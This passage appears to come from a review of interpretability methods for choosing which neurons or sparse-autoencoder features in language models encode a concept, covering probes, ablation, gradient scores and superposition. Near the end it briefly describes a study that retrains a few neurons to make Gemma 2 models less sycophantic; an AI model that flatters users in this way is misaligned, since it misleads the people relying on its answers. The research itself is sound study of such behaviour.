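The selected units perform much better than the random units, both individually and in small sets. In large sets, the random units perform better because their errors cancel out more completely.

Derogar Odolou and colleagues also tested small sets of 4 to 256 units on two other collections of questions. This time, each random set had the same number of units from each layer as the selected set. On TriviaQA, which tests general knowledge, the selected units beat the random average at every size in all three models, and their advantage was largest in the smallest sets. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, they beat it only in sets of up to 64 units in Mistral and 128 in Llama, and at no size in Qwen.

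The two experiments use different set sizes, different questions and random units from different layers, so set size may not be the only reason their results differ. They also test only one direct ranking, the weighted mean difference. It offers little advantage when a probe can use thousands of units, but the experiments don't show that a probe-based ranking would have done better.

*Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) compares both kinds of selection with random neurons, for medical hallucinations in four models. According to Derogar Odolou and colleagues, its direct method ranks MLP units within a single layer by AUROC. The detection scores, also AUROCs, are almost the same for all three selections:

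| Model | Top-ranked units | L1 sparse probe | Random units |
|---|---|---|---|
| BioMistral | 0.808 | 0.804 | 0.807 |
| Meditron | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.789 |
| PMC-LLaMA | 0.767 | 0.766 | 0.763 |
| Llama-3.1 | 0.863 | 0.854 | 0.858 |

The direct ranking does better than the L1 probe in three models and worse in one, but the differences are all less than 0.01, too small to favour either rule. In BioMistral and Llama-3.1, the L1 probe does slightly worse than random units. The L1 probe sets the number of units automatically, so it may have used a different number from the other two methods.

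Selection mattered more in the earlier studies that used fewer neurons. Gurnee and colleagues' selected units outperformed random ones by a wide margin when the probe had one unit, and by about half that margin when it had eight. Gao and colleagues' small set of hallucination neurons in Mistral-7B also clearly outperformed random ones on general-knowledge questions. A researcher who wants to tell two rankings apart by accuracy should therefore use sets small enough that both outperform random neurons from the same layers by a wide margin.

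## Does the model use the neurons that are selected?

Researchers test whether a model needs the selected neurons by changing their activations and checking what the model then predicts. In the main test of this kind on BERT, the neurons with the largest mean differences usually had the most effect, but the test's design favors such neurons.

### Removing a property

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested whether BERT uses six properties of a text when it predicts words. They removed each property from the hidden state in three steps:

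1. Train a linear probe to predict the property.
2. Remove the directions that the probe uses from every hidden state.
3. Train a new probe on what is left, and repeat until no linear probe does much better than guessing the most common label.

If the probe has a single weight vector $w$, the removal step is

$$h \leftarrow h - \frac{w \cdot h}{w \cdot w}\,w$$

After this, $w \cdot h$ is zero for every word, so the probe can no longer distinguish the labels. BERT then predicts words from the altered hidden states. If it relies on the property, its predictions should get worse.

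They could also get worse simply because part of the hidden state is missing, so Elazar and colleagues removed the same number of random directions as a control. The table shows the results for BERT's final layer when the word to be predicted is visible in the input:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word accuracy, intact | Random directions removed | Property removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
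| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 76.0 | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 585 | 89.5 | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 264 | 92.3 | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 |
| Type of name | 133 | 93.5 | 94.0 | 92.6 | 83.1 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.0 | 93.9 | 94.3 |

A probe could easily decode both phrase starts and parts of speech from BERT, but BERT's final prediction step relied only on parts of speech. A probe detected phrase starts with 85 per cent accuracy (guessing gives 59), yet BERT predicted words just as well without this information. Removing information about the 12 part-of-speech tags left word accuracy 28 points below the random control.

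Elazar and colleagues also count grammatical relations among the properties that BERT uses, because removing them lowered accuracy by 87 points. But this removed 738 of the 768 directions, and removing 738 random ones lowered accuracy by 82 points. When they hid the word from BERT, both removals left accuracy at 4.67 per cent. So there is little evidence that BERT needs grammatical relations in particular.

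They found no correlation between a property's probe accuracy and the effect of removing it. With only six properties, a rank correlation would have to reach about 0.89 to be significant, so the result for phrase boundaries is better evidence that a model may not use what a probe can decode.

The experiments with hidden words show more clearly what BERT does with parts of speech. Removing the 12 tags lowered accuracy from 57.0 to 33.3 per cent, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.6. Accuracy on conjunctions fell from 78.0 to 4.3 per cent, but on nouns only from 42.9 to 34.3. In some sentences BERT predicted "rotate", "say" and "final" in place of "and", "of" and "a". It no longer predicted the right kind of word in these cases, as one would expect if it had been using parts of speech.

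The layer where a probe does best may not be the layer where the information matters most. When Elazar and colleagues removed part-of-speech information for hidden words, the damage was greatest at layer 12 and around layer 3, though probes could decode that information accurately only towards the last layers. Later layers can also rebuild missing information. When the words were visible and the information was removed from one of the first seven layers, probes on later layers lost only 6 to 13 points.

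Amnesic probing does not identify neurons, because each direction it removes combines all 768 coordinates. It also removes anything correlated with the property that a linear probe can use, and leaves behind information that only a nonlinear classifier could find.

### Turning "sleeps" into "slept"

Erasing tense removes information without replacing it with another tense. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) distinguishes this removal from changing the value a representation encodes. Antverg and Belinkov tried both on individual hidden-state coordinates, using English, Spanish and French text.

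They removed information by setting the selected neurons to zero (ablation). In most cases, they could ablate about 400 of the 768 neurons in layer 2, or 200 to 300 in layers 7 and 12, without increasing errors. When errors appeared, BERT mostly predicted common words such as "and" or "if" instead of the same verb in another tense. The three rankings showed no clear differences, and a reversed ranking sometimes did better than the original.

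Their other method, translation, moves each selected neuron towards its average for the other value:

$$h_j \leftarrow h_j + \alpha_j\big(q_j(z') - q_j(z)\big)$$

Here $q_j(z)$ is the neuron's average for the current value, such as present tense, and $q_j(z')$ is its average for the new one. The coefficient $\alpha_j$ falls from 8 for the top-ranked neuron to 0 for the lowest-ranked. Antverg and Belinkov chose 8 using separate data, because smaller values changed too few words as intended and larger ones caused too many other errors.

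A change counted as successful if BERT predicted the same word with a different grammatical value, such as "made" for "makes", but not if it predicted a different word, such as "prepared". Translating the 50 neurons with the largest mean differences for Spanish gender in layer 2 gave 37 per cent successful changes and an overall error rate of 49 per cent. Setting the same neurons to zero gave 0 per cent successful changes and an error rate of 1 per cent.

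As they translated more neurons, the success rate rose and then levelled off. The table shows the rate at that point in multilingual BERT, with the number of neurons in brackets:

| Property and layer | Linear probe weights | Greedy Gaussian | Mean difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| English tense, layer 2 | 39% (60) | 26% (150) | 38% (30) |
| English tense, layer 7 | 37% (50) | 34% (70) | 34% (30) |
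| English tense, layer 12 | 51% (60) | 41% (120) | 46% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 2 | 28% (110) | 19% (100) | 35% (60) |
| Spanish number, layer 7 | 26% (50) | 20% (40) | 25% (30) |
| Spanish number, layer 12 | 23% (150) | 16% (140) | 40% (80) |
| Spanish gender, layer 2 | 29% (50) | 25% (80) | 37% (50) |
| Spanish gender, layer 7 | 29% (50) | 31% (50) | 33% (30) |
| Spanish gender, layer 12 | 26% (130) | 16% (110) | 35% (60) |

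For English tense, the linear probe's weights did slightly better in all three layers but needed 50 or 60 neurons, compared with 30 for the mean difference. Across the 24 combinations of language, property and layer in multilingual BERT, the mean difference had the highest success rate in 19 and the linear weights in five. The greedy Gaussian ranking never came first, although it had been best for small sets in the probing tests.

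The lead was smaller in other models. In XLM-R, the mean difference came first in 11 combinations and the linear weights in eight, with five ties. In three models trained on one language each, the mean difference came first without a tie in 13 of 24 combinations.

Antverg and Belinkov conclude that the mean difference tends to select neurons that the model uses. They say it also selects neurons the model uses for other purposes, because changing the selected neurons caused more errors of other kinds too. They did not hide any words, so BERT's input contained "sleeps" and BERT normally just reproduced it. Elazar and colleagues found that BERT can use a property differently when it has to predict a hidden word from its context, so the same neurons might matter less in that case.

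### Did the largest edits win?

Translation moves each neuron in proportion to its mean difference, so a ranking by mean difference also makes the largest edits. Let $\delta_j$ be the neuron's mean difference, past minus present, and $g_j$ its sensitivity, meaning how much BERT's preference for "slept" over "sleeps" changes per unit of change in the neuron. For small edits, the total effect of translating a set $S$ of neurons is roughly

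$$\text{change in preference} \approx \sum_{j \in S} \alpha_j\, g_j\, \delta_j$$

The mean difference ranks neurons by the size of $\delta_j$ and does not use $g_j$. If a property has two values, no other ranking gives a larger total edit with the same number of neurons, because this one selects the neurons with the largest gaps and assigns the largest coefficients to the largest gaps.

Suppose one neuron has a gap of 3 and a sensitivity of 1, and another has a gap of 1 and a sensitivity of 2. With a coefficient of 8, translating the first shifts BERT's preference by 24 and translating the second shifts it by 16, so the first looks more important. But if both moved by the same amount, the second would have twice the effect.

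Translation also leaves a suppressor neuron's activation unchanged when its gap is zero, even if the model relies on that neuron to cancel noise. A probe-based ranking therefore gets no credit for finding such a neuron.

Larger edits could also explain why the mean difference caused more errors of every kind, and why reversed rankings, which for the mean difference begin with the smallest gaps, didn't affect the output.

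One argument for editing neurons by unequal amounts is that neurons with larger gaps change more on average when a verb changes from present to past, and may therefore carry more of the tense signal. Translation with a coefficient of 1 would imitate this natural change, but a coefficient of 8 goes far beyond it. If a neuron averages 0 for present tense and 1 for past tense, a coefficient of 8 moves it from around 0 to around 8.

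Edit size can't explain every result either. For English tense, the linear weights did better, although their edits can't have been larger for the same number of neurons. In layer 7 of XLM-R, they successfully changed 34 per cent of the verbs, compared with 9 per cent for the mean difference. A bigger edit isn't always an advantage, because a very large one might damage the word instead of changing its tense.

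Antverg and Belinkov report no control for edit size. The more recent intervention studies described below don't provide one either, because they compare selections by setting neurons to zero. A suitable control would scale the edits so that they move the hidden state by the same total distance for every ranking. If the mean difference still changed more verbs, the model's choice of tense would be more sensitive to the neurons it selects. If it no longer did, the size of the edits would explain the original result.

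The distance is best measured in each neuron's own standard deviations, because neurons differ so much in scale. The control should also include random neurons with edits scaled up to the same size, to show how much damage any edit that large does. Someone who only wants to switch the tense of a model's output doesn't need any of this and can use the ranking that works best.

### What ablation can miss or exaggerate

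Removing a neuron that the model uses may have no effect if other neurons can do the same job. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) found six MLP units in Llama-3.1-8B that promote words starting with a vowel after "an". In the six layers containing these units, they set all MLP units to zero except these six and four others that matter for many kinds of text. They then removed every possible combination of the six units and used KL divergence, which is zero if nothing changes, to measure how far the prediction moved from the original.

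| Units removed from the six | Average KL divergence |
|---|---|
| None | 0.06 |
| Any one | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| The strongest unit and one other | 0.65 |
| These two and a third | 2.20 |
| All six | 4.56 |

The strongest unit restores most of the original prediction when it is the only one left, but removing only that unit makes almost no difference. Removing the units one at a time would therefore suggest that the model uses none of them. In another group, which helps the model copy a name from earlier in the text, removing a single unit raised the divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

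Ablation can also make a neuron look more important than it is, because the replacement value may be one the neuron doesn't normally take. Suppose a neuron's activation stays between 4.9 and 5.1 whatever the text. It carries almost no information, but later layers were trained with a value near 5, so setting it to zero could disrupt them badly. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, 2024) describes ablation as both removing information and adding noise.

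Mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's value with its average over a dataset, would change the value by at most 0.1 in this example. But the average can also be an unusual value. If a neuron is near −1 for present tense and near +1 for past tense, its average is close to 0, a value it may rarely take.

Resampled ablation replaces a neuron's activation with its value on another input, so each activation is one that the model has produced. Blicharz and Grunwald did a version of this by copying activations between human-written and machine-written texts. However, this method adds information about the other input as well as removing information about the original. The copied value may also be unusual in combination with the values of the unchanged neurons.

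Pochinkov and colleagues compared these methods on units inside the attention part of each layer, along with peak ablation, which uses the neuron's most common value. They replaced a random half of the units and measured how often the model's top prediction was still correct:

| Replacement | OPT 1.3B | Mistral 7B | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.1% | 60.1% | 73.0% |
| Most common value | 44.5% | 51.3% | 52.6% |
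| Average | 42.4% | 49.7% | 51.1% |
| Zero | 41.8% | 48.0% | 48.7% |
| Value from another input | 26.0–29.9% | 17.9–27.0% | 16.1–24.8% |

Zero and mean ablation did similar damage, probably because most of these units have activations centred on zero. The two methods could differ much more for hidden-state coordinates that stay far from zero. Resampling did the most damage, but it copied values from random characters, random word pieces or unrelated generated text, which gave the model wrong information about the whole text. Copying a few neurons' activations from the same sentence in another tense would be a much milder change.

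If a set of neurons seems important under zero ablation but not under mean ablation, a likely reason is that zero is an unnatural activation for those neurons. If the set seems unimportant under both, the model may still use it but have other neurons that can take over.

### Culture and prose style

Zhao and colleagues tested whether ablation has a specific effect. For each cultural group, they set the top 1 per cent of MLP units to zero and compared the model's accuracy on questions about that culture with its accuracy on questions about the others. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

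| Score | Qwen: same culture | Qwen: others | Pangea: same culture | Pangea: others | LLaVA: same culture | LLaVA: others |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firing probability | +0.96 | +1.07 | +1.00 | +0.89 | −2.50 | −2.74 |
| Entropy (LAPE) | +0.56 | +0.61 | −0.74 | −0.37 | −4.43 | −4.44 |
| Difference from the average | −4.64 | −1.31 | −4.20 | −1.34 | −1.46 | −0.53 |
| Margin over the next culture | −5.52 | −0.64 | −4.33 | −0.72 | −1.39 | −0.63 |

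In Qwen and Pangea, the units selected by difference or margin affected accuracy on the culture they were selected for much more than accuracy on other cultures. Random units lowered Qwen's accuracy by only 0.19 points. These direct rankings therefore found units that the two models use more for one culture than for others. The effects are modest, since a drop of 5.52 points is about eight questions for a culture with 150.

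The LLaVA results show why the comparison with other cultures matters. LAPE caused the largest drop in accuracy on the target culture, 4.43 points, but the same units lowered accuracy on other cultures by 4.44 points, so they weren't specific to a culture.

In Qwen and Pangea, zeroing the units selected by the margin affected other cultures less than zeroing those selected by the difference score. This may be because the difference score ignores the sign of the difference, so it also selects units that fire unusually rarely for a culture. Zeroing such a unit would change little for that culture and more for the others. Zhao and colleagues did not test any probe-based rankings, so their results show only that the units found by some direct rankings are more specific to a culture than those found by others.

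Enkhbayar set to zero 50 of the units in one layer that best distinguished Melville's prose from GPT-4's imitation, and a score for literary style improved from 0.793 to 0.997. He concludes that neurons that respond to literary text may not help produce it.

That is possible, but this is weak evidence for it. The score combines only short words, sentence length and commas, and Enkhbayar reports no comparison with random units. Removing one unit lowered the score by 13.4 per cent, removing five lowered it by 8.0 per cent, and removing ten or more raised it. Amplifying units that respond more to Melville also produced more short words, longer sentences and more commas. If removing and amplifying such units both raise the score, the score may partly reflect any disturbance to the model.

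### Scoring neurons by their effect on the output

Both ranking rules use only activations and labels. A third rule ranks neurons by how much they affect the model's output. Kavuri, Shroff and Mishra (2025), in *NEAT*, do this by setting one MLP unit at a time to zero and measuring the effect on words that represent a concept, such as a list of hateful terms:

$$E_j = \sum_{t \in T} \big|\log p_{-j}(t) - \log p(t)\big|$$

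Here $T$ is the list of words, and $p(t)$ and $p_{-j}(t)$ are the probabilities of word $t$ with unit $j$ intact and with it set to zero. Testing every unit on every example would take far too long, so Kavuri and colleagues take two shortcuts. They average the hidden states of all the examples into one vector, which they give the model as its input, and they send each layer's output straight to the final prediction step. However, the average may not resemble any real input, and the score leaves out any effect a unit has through later layers.

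Gradients give a cheap estimate on real text. A gradient measures how fast the output changes as a neuron's activation changes, and one backward pass through the model, the calculation also used in training, gives the gradients for all neurons at once. Shilov and colleagues score each MLP unit by

$$a_j = \left| h_j \, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat{y})}{\partial h_j} \right|$$

where $h_j$ is the unit's activation and $\hat{y}$ is the model's most likely next word. The gradient shows how sensitive the prediction is to the unit, and the activation shows how far the unit would have to move to reach zero. Their product approximates the effect of setting the unit to zero.

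A researcher can adapt this to tense by changing both factors. She would take the gradient of the model's preference for "slept" over "sleeps", average it over many sentences to get $\bar{g}_j$, and multiply it by the mean difference:

$$s_j = |\delta_j\, \bar{g}_j|$$

This approximates the effect of shifting the neuron's activation by its mean difference, so it corrects the main weakness of ranking by $\delta_j$ alone. A suppressor with no mean difference would still score zero. The concept must also show in the model's choice of words, which is easier to arrange for tense than for, say, whether a machine wrote the text.

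Shilov and colleagues checked their score against units in layer 18 of Llama-3.1-8B that earlier research had linked to arithmetic. The 40 highest-scoring of the layer's 14,336 units included 17 of the 28 known units for addition and 14 of the 15 for questions about weekdays.

They also compared eight scores on a larger scale. For each score, they took the top five units per layer on a million prompts and grouped units that often appeared together. A group explained a new prompt if removing it changed the prediction substantially, while keeping it and removing nearly all other MLP units in the same layers preserved the prediction. The table shows the share of about 850,000 prompts that at least one group explained:

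| Score | Prompts explained |
|---|---|
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction | 9.94% |
| Standardised activation × the same gradient | 9.04% |
| Activation × gradient of the actual next word | 8.88% |
| Activation × gradient of the top prediction's lead over the second | 8.74% |
| Gradient alone | 6.31% |
| Activation × size of the unit's output weights | 2.74% |
| Activation alone | 2.72% |
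| Standardised activation | 2.53% |
| Baseline with units shuffled between groups | 2.91% |

All five scores that use gradients did much better than the three that don't. Considering a unit's output weights as well as its activation, as Derogar Odolou and colleagues did in their hallucination study, was almost no better than using activation alone. The size of a unit's output is apparently a poor indicator of whether it affects the prediction.

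The activation-only scores did no better than the shuffled baseline, but this baseline is stronger than a random choice of neurons. It keeps units that the gradient score selected and only shuffles how they are grouped.

These results don't show that gradients work better than the mean difference or a probe. The experiment uses no labelled concept, and the activation-only scores measure how active a unit is on one prompt, not how its activity differs between past and present tense. The test also favours the winning score, which estimates the effect of setting a unit to zero, because that is the intervention the test uses. Antverg and Belinkov's experiment has a similar problem, since the best-performing ranking resembles the intervention used to evaluate it.

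Gradients can also miss neurons that can substitute for each other. Suppose two neurons both have an activation of 1, and a later unit computes $\min(h_1 + h_2, 1)$. A small change in either activation leaves the output at 1, so both gradients are zero. Setting just one neuron to zero also leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero lowers it to 0.

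## Is a single neuron the right thing to select?

A single neuron is often the wrong thing to select. Trained probes and activation statistics both give each neuron a score, which makes sense only if information about the concept corresponds to individual neurons. A model may instead spread a concept thinly over a whole layer, or use one neuron for several unrelated things. Some researchers now select learned features instead of neurons, but they still have to rank the features, mostly by the same two rules.

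### A concept spread over every neuron

Suppose tense shifts all 768 coordinates of a hidden state by the same small amount, and each coordinate also has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1. Let the average past-tense vector and the average present-tense vector be 3 apart. Each neuron's mean difference is then $3/\sqrt{768}$, or about 0.11, and the best classifier on any $k$ neurons has an accuracy of

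$$\Phi\left(\tfrac{3}{2}\sqrt{k/768}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is again the cumulative normal distribution.

| Neurons used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 57% |
| 100 | 71% |
| 384 | 86% |
| 768 | 93% |

All 768 neurons are equally informative, so no order is better than any other, but both rules would still rank them. With 1,000 verbs per tense, the largest measured gap would be about 0.25, more than twice the true value, purely because of sampling error. A new sample of verbs would probably put a different neuron first.

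Now describe the same activations on rotated axes. A rotation $R$ turns each activation vector $h$ into $Rh$, the mean differences $\delta$ into $R\delta$ and the probe's weights $w$ into $Rw$. The probe's output doesn't change:

$$(Rw)\cdot(Rh) = w\cdot h$$

But the individual entries of $\delta$ and $w$ do change, and both rankings depend on them. If the first new axis points along $\delta$, the first coordinate has a mean difference of 3 and classifies 93 per cent of verbs correctly by itself, while the other 767 have no mean difference. The activations contain the same information as before, but the mean difference between tenses is now in one coordinate instead of spread across all 768.

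An L2 penalty doesn't affect this argument, because rotation preserves the sum of the squared weights. But an L1 penalty depends on the axes. In the example, the absolute weights add up to 83 before the rotation and 3 after it, so the same classifier's L1 penalty is 28 times as large on the original axes. A sparse probe therefore works well only if the concept lines up with a few of the axes it is given.

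Real hidden states are less extreme than this example. In multilingual BERT, two coordinates largely separate English past from present tense, which they could not do if the model spread tense evenly across all its coordinates.

### Why MLP units have a better claim

MLP units form a privileged basis because the layer applies its nonlinear function to each unit separately, so rotating them changes what the layer computes.

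The function $\max(0, x)$ turns negative values into zero, so if two units have inputs of 1 and −1, it outputs 1 and 0. If we first rotate the inputs by 45 degrees, they become 1.41 and 0, which the function leaves unchanged. Rotating back gives 1 and −1 instead of 1 and 0, so the layer now computes something different.

Gurnee and colleagues argue that applying a nonlinear function to each neuron separately encourages a model to align features with individual neurons. A feature here is any property of the input that the model represents, whether or not anyone has labelled it. Two features can vary independently if each has its own neuron, but if they share one, they pass through the same nonlinear function and can interfere with each other.

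They tested the argument on two-word phrases such as "social security" in early layers of a one-billion-parameter Pythia model. For each phrase, they took the 100 units with the largest mean differences, trained a probe on each unit alone and kept the 50 best scores. They then multiplied the activations by a random matrix, which mixes every unit into every new coordinate, and repeated the procedure. The original units predicted the phrases better than the mixtures did. A researcher could run the same comparison on hidden-state coordinates to see whether they predict her concept better than arbitrary directions do.

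### More features than neurons

Even MLP units can't have one feature each, because there are too many features. Gurnee and colleagues point out that GPT-3 has probably learned about more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million). They describe superposition as a way round this limit, in which the model gives each feature its own direction in activation space. When there are more directions than dimensions, they can't all be at right angles to one another.

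Their simplest construction stores any number of features in two numbers, as long as only one feature is present at a time. For five features, it uses five arrows from the centre of a circle, 72 degrees apart and 1.20 long. The model stores a feature as the two coordinates of its arrow. To read it back, the model takes the dot product of the stored pair with each of the five arrows, subtracts 0.447 and sets negative results to zero. The dot product is 1.447 for the stored feature, 0.447 for its two neighbours and −1.171 for the other two, so the result is 1 for the stored feature and 0 for the rest.

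The method fails when two non-neighbouring features are present together. The stored pair is then the sum of their arrows, and reading it back gives 0 for both of them and 0.447 for the absent feature between them. Two-word phrases avoid this problem because a text can't have both "social security" and "prime factors" at the same position.

This construction shows how a hidden state can store features. MLP neurons also have to compute them, and Gurnee and colleagues say that superposition there is less well understood. But if a layer responds to more features than it has neurons, some neurons must respond to several. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature monosemantic. A polysemantic neuron doesn't prove superposition, because even features that could each have had their own neuron would be mixed if their directions were rotated relative to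 the neuron axes.

### Phrases and contexts

Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition by probing for 21 two-word phrases. For each phrase, they used 2,000 snippets that ended with it and 8,000 that ended with a word pair sharing only one of its words. Many individual MLP units separated the two groups almost perfectly. But on 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of general text, the same units fired on a huge variety of unrelated phrases. One unit in the smallest model fired on both "prime factors" and "International Coven".

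The model could still recognise a phrase from several units together. In one layer, three units fired on "social security", but each also fired on many other phrases, sometimes more strongly. Yet their summed activation separated "social security" almost perfectly from every other combination of tokens in the data. To see why, suppose each unit has an activation of 1 on "social security" and on its own list of other phrases. If the lists don't overlap, the sum is 3 for "social security" and at most 1 for anything else. A ranking with these units as its top three identifies the right set, but it would be wrong to call any one of them the "social security" neuron.

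The arrow construction needs larger weights and more negative biases as the number of features grows. Gurnee and colleagues found this pattern mainly in the first quarter of the models' layers, though they acknowledge that something other than superposition might cause it.

In the middle layers, they found units that seemed to respond to a single feature of the whole context, such as French text or code in the programming language Go. One unit fired on the word "return" only in Go code, although many programming languages use that word. They found these units by probing activations averaged over whole passages. They then checked every token separately, which ruled out the possibility that the French unit responded only to French nouns.

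Setting a context unit to zero made the model's predictions worse in that unit's context and hardly affected them in other contexts. Zeroing one unit raised the average prediction loss on French text by 8 per cent in the smallest model, which has 12,288 MLP units, but by only 0.2 per cent in the largest, which has 524,288. A unit in a large model can therefore respond to French very reliably and still contribute very little to how the model processes French, perhaps because other units have similar functions.

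Gurnee and colleagues also found units that predicted a person's gender or occupation, or whether the person was alive. Ablating these units one at a time had very little effect on the model's answers to questions about the same facts. The model may have computed the facts earlier, or other units may have compensated.

Gurnee and colleagues found no small set of units that indicated whether a factual statement was false. Accuracy kept improving until the probe used about 1,024 units, reaching 90 per cent in the best layer. This looks more like a concept spread across many units than like the French unit. They suspect that the probe detected the model's confusion at an unexpected word rather than falsehood itself.

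### What changes in larger models

Across seven models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, predicting a concept took fewer units on average in larger models, but the trend varied by concept. Programming languages and facts about people became easier to predict from a few units as models grew, while there was little change for parts of speech and two-word phrases. For some of the simplest properties of the text, prediction took the fewest units in the smallest models.

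Gurnee and colleagues suggest that increasing a model's size has two opposing effects. A larger model can dedicate units to rarer features, which makes those features easier to find, but it can also split a broad feature into narrower ones. A small model might have one unit for words in capitals, while a large one has separate units for abbreviations, constants in Python code and emphasis in internet posts. A researcher who ranks the large model's units by how well they predict capitals would then find that no single unit does so well, even though each of these units has a clear meaning.

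Splitting and superposition can therefore produce the same probing result, with low accuracy for one unit and high accuracy for several. A researcher can tell them apart by checking which units fire together. If "athlete" is split among units for different sports, each athlete's name should activate only one of them. If the units hold "athlete" in superposition, several should fire on every athlete's name. This check doesn't work for combinations such as "living female footballer", because units with the separate meanings "living", "female" and "football" would also fire together.

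### Perfect on the test, different in the wild

The phrase units scored almost perfectly because the probing data contained few of the other things they respond to. Gurnee and colleagues found a similar problem with a unit that detected titles of research papers with an F1 score above 0.95. In full papers, titles accounted for less than half of its activations, and section headings accounted for the rest.

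A high position in a direct ranking doesn't show that most of a neuron's activations come from the concept. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a neuron fires on 98 per cent of title words and 0.1 per cent of other words. If half the examples are title words, 99.9 per cent of the neuron's activations fall on titles. If only one word in a thousand is a title word, about half of them do. The neuron's mean difference and AUROC are the same in both cases, because neither depends on how common titles are.

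The remedy is to run the model on a large body of ordinary text and count what the selected neuron fires on, without reweighting the classes. Looking only at the strongest activations can also mislead. In a search of 10 billion tokens, 16 of the 20 strongest activations of the "prime factors" unit came from a fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe", although the unit had many other uses.

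Computing the neuron's average activation for every token in the vocabulary is more informative. Gurnee and colleagues did this and found that most of their athlete neurons responded to a sport in general, while the one for ice hockey seemed to respond to Canada. For MLP neurons, they also multiplied the output weights by the matrix that turns hidden states into token predictions, which shows which tokens a neuron makes more or less likely. Neurons that fired at the end of a sentence mostly promoted tokens with a capital letter, but also a few lower-case ones such as "amazon" and "wordpress", which suggests that these neurons help to write web addresses.

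None of these checks can prove that a neuron responds to only one thing. A random sample may not contain a rare trigger, so the researcher also has to search text where she would not expect the concept. The French unit, for example, fired on French names in text written in other languages.

### Do sparse autoencoders settle the dispute?

If a model's features are directions that don't line up with neurons, a researcher can try to learn the directions first. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rebuild each activation vector $h$ from a few entries in a long list of directions:

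$$h \approx b + \sum_f z_f\, d_f$$

Here $d_f$ is the direction of feature $f$, $z_f$ is its activation and $b$ is a constant vector. Training keeps most of the $z_f$ at zero. Researchers also call the entries of this list features, hoping that each matches one feature of the model. Since the autoencoder learns its own directions, the axes of the hidden state no longer matter much.

However, the list of features can change with the size of the autoencoder. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) reports that a larger autoencoder may learn narrower, combined concepts as well as concepts that a smaller one missed. A researcher looking for tense might therefore find one feature in a small autoencoder and several in a large one.

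She also has to choose among far more columns than before, often tens of thousands. Recent papers use much the same rules for this as for neurons. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) ranks features by mean difference, after dividing each feature's activations by their average nonzero value. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) uses the mutual information between the label and whether a feature fires. *A Few Bad Neurons*, the sycophancy study mentioned at the start, uses probe weights.

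Differences in scale can distort a ranking of features by raw mean difference, just as they can for neurons. The division in *Beyond SAEs* corrects for this. Tyagi and Heimersheim warn of the problem but kept the raw ranking, because they selected 1,024 features and understood from earlier work that the correction helps only when selecting fewer than 32.

The two rules also disagree in *From Isolation to Entanglement* (2025), which repeated Gurnee and colleagues' comparison with correlated concepts. L1 probe weights selected better at small $k$, and the mean difference generally overtook them between $k = 5$ and $k = 10$. Gurnee and colleagues had found the opposite, with the mean difference better for one unit and L1 weights better for eight. The correlations might explain part of the reversal, because a probe can partly discount a unit that only tracks a correlated concept, while the mean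 difference can't, and one wrong choice matters most when $k$ is small.

### Testing autoencoder features on 113 datasets

Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, used both rules in sequence. They first kept the features, usually 16 or 128, with the largest absolute mean differences, then trained an L1 probe on them. Their main tests used the last token's hidden state in Gemma-2-9B on 113 binary classification tasks.

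For each dataset, they picked the method with the best validation score, first from five ordinary classifiers on the hidden state and then from those five plus the autoencoder probes. With plenty of balanced data, an autoencoder probe had the best validation score on 14 of the 113 datasets, but adding the probes slightly lowered the average test score. Adding them did not help on average when examples were scarce or classes were unbalanced. When some labels were wrong, the probes did no better than logistic regression in a direct comparison.

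Autoencoder probes won less often against a stronger baseline. When Kantamneni and colleagues took each autoencoder feature's maximum activation over the whole text, autoencoder probes beat ordinary last-token probes on 19.6 per cent of 60 datasets. The figure fell to 8.7 per cent when the ordinary probes could also use the whole text, through learned weights on the tokens.

Single features had the same weakness as single neurons. One feature detected the phrase "living room" with an AUROC of 0.99 in English, but only 0.64 after translation into French. It didn't fire on the French phrase, so it represented the English expression rather than the idea of a living room.

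Readable descriptions did not identify the best-performing feature. Kantamneni and colleagues had one language model describe the eight features with the largest mean differences for "living room" and another rank them by relevance. The lowest-ranked feature, which apparently represented laboratory equipment, had the highest AUROC of the eight on the French text (0.65).

Other selected features relied on accidental patterns in the data. In a dataset of human and ChatGPT text, one feature reached an AUROC of 0.82 although it fired mainly on full stops and other punctuation. ChatGPT's texts ended with a full stop more often than the human texts, which more often ended with a space. Kantamneni and colleagues ran an ordinary probe on general text and saw that it relied on punctuation too.

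A single feature had an advantage when many labels were wrong. In a collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical, a majority of three language models disagreed with a quarter of the labels they checked. On those disputed sentences, one feature agreed with the models more often than a 128-feature probe did, and far more often than an ordinary probe. A classifier with only one input is presumably less able to learn the mistakes in its training labels. However, the feature and both probes were about equally accurate on the whole test set.

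These experiments measure prediction, so features may still be easier to interpret than neurons. But they do show that researchers who switch from neurons to features still need to test whether a selected feature matches the concept.

### From features back to neurons

*A Few Bad Neurons* uses an autoencoder only as a step towards selecting neurons. Its aim is to make two Gemma 2 models less sycophantic by retraining a small part of each:

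1. Run an autoencoder on the input to the MLP block in several layers, and record how strongly each feature fires on sycophantic and other answers.
2. Train a linear probe on these features to tell the two kinds of answer apart.
3. Multiply each feature's probe weight $w_f$ by its direction $d_f$ and add up the results, which gives one score per coordinate.
4. Keep the coordinates with the largest absolute scores until they hold 20 per cent of the total.
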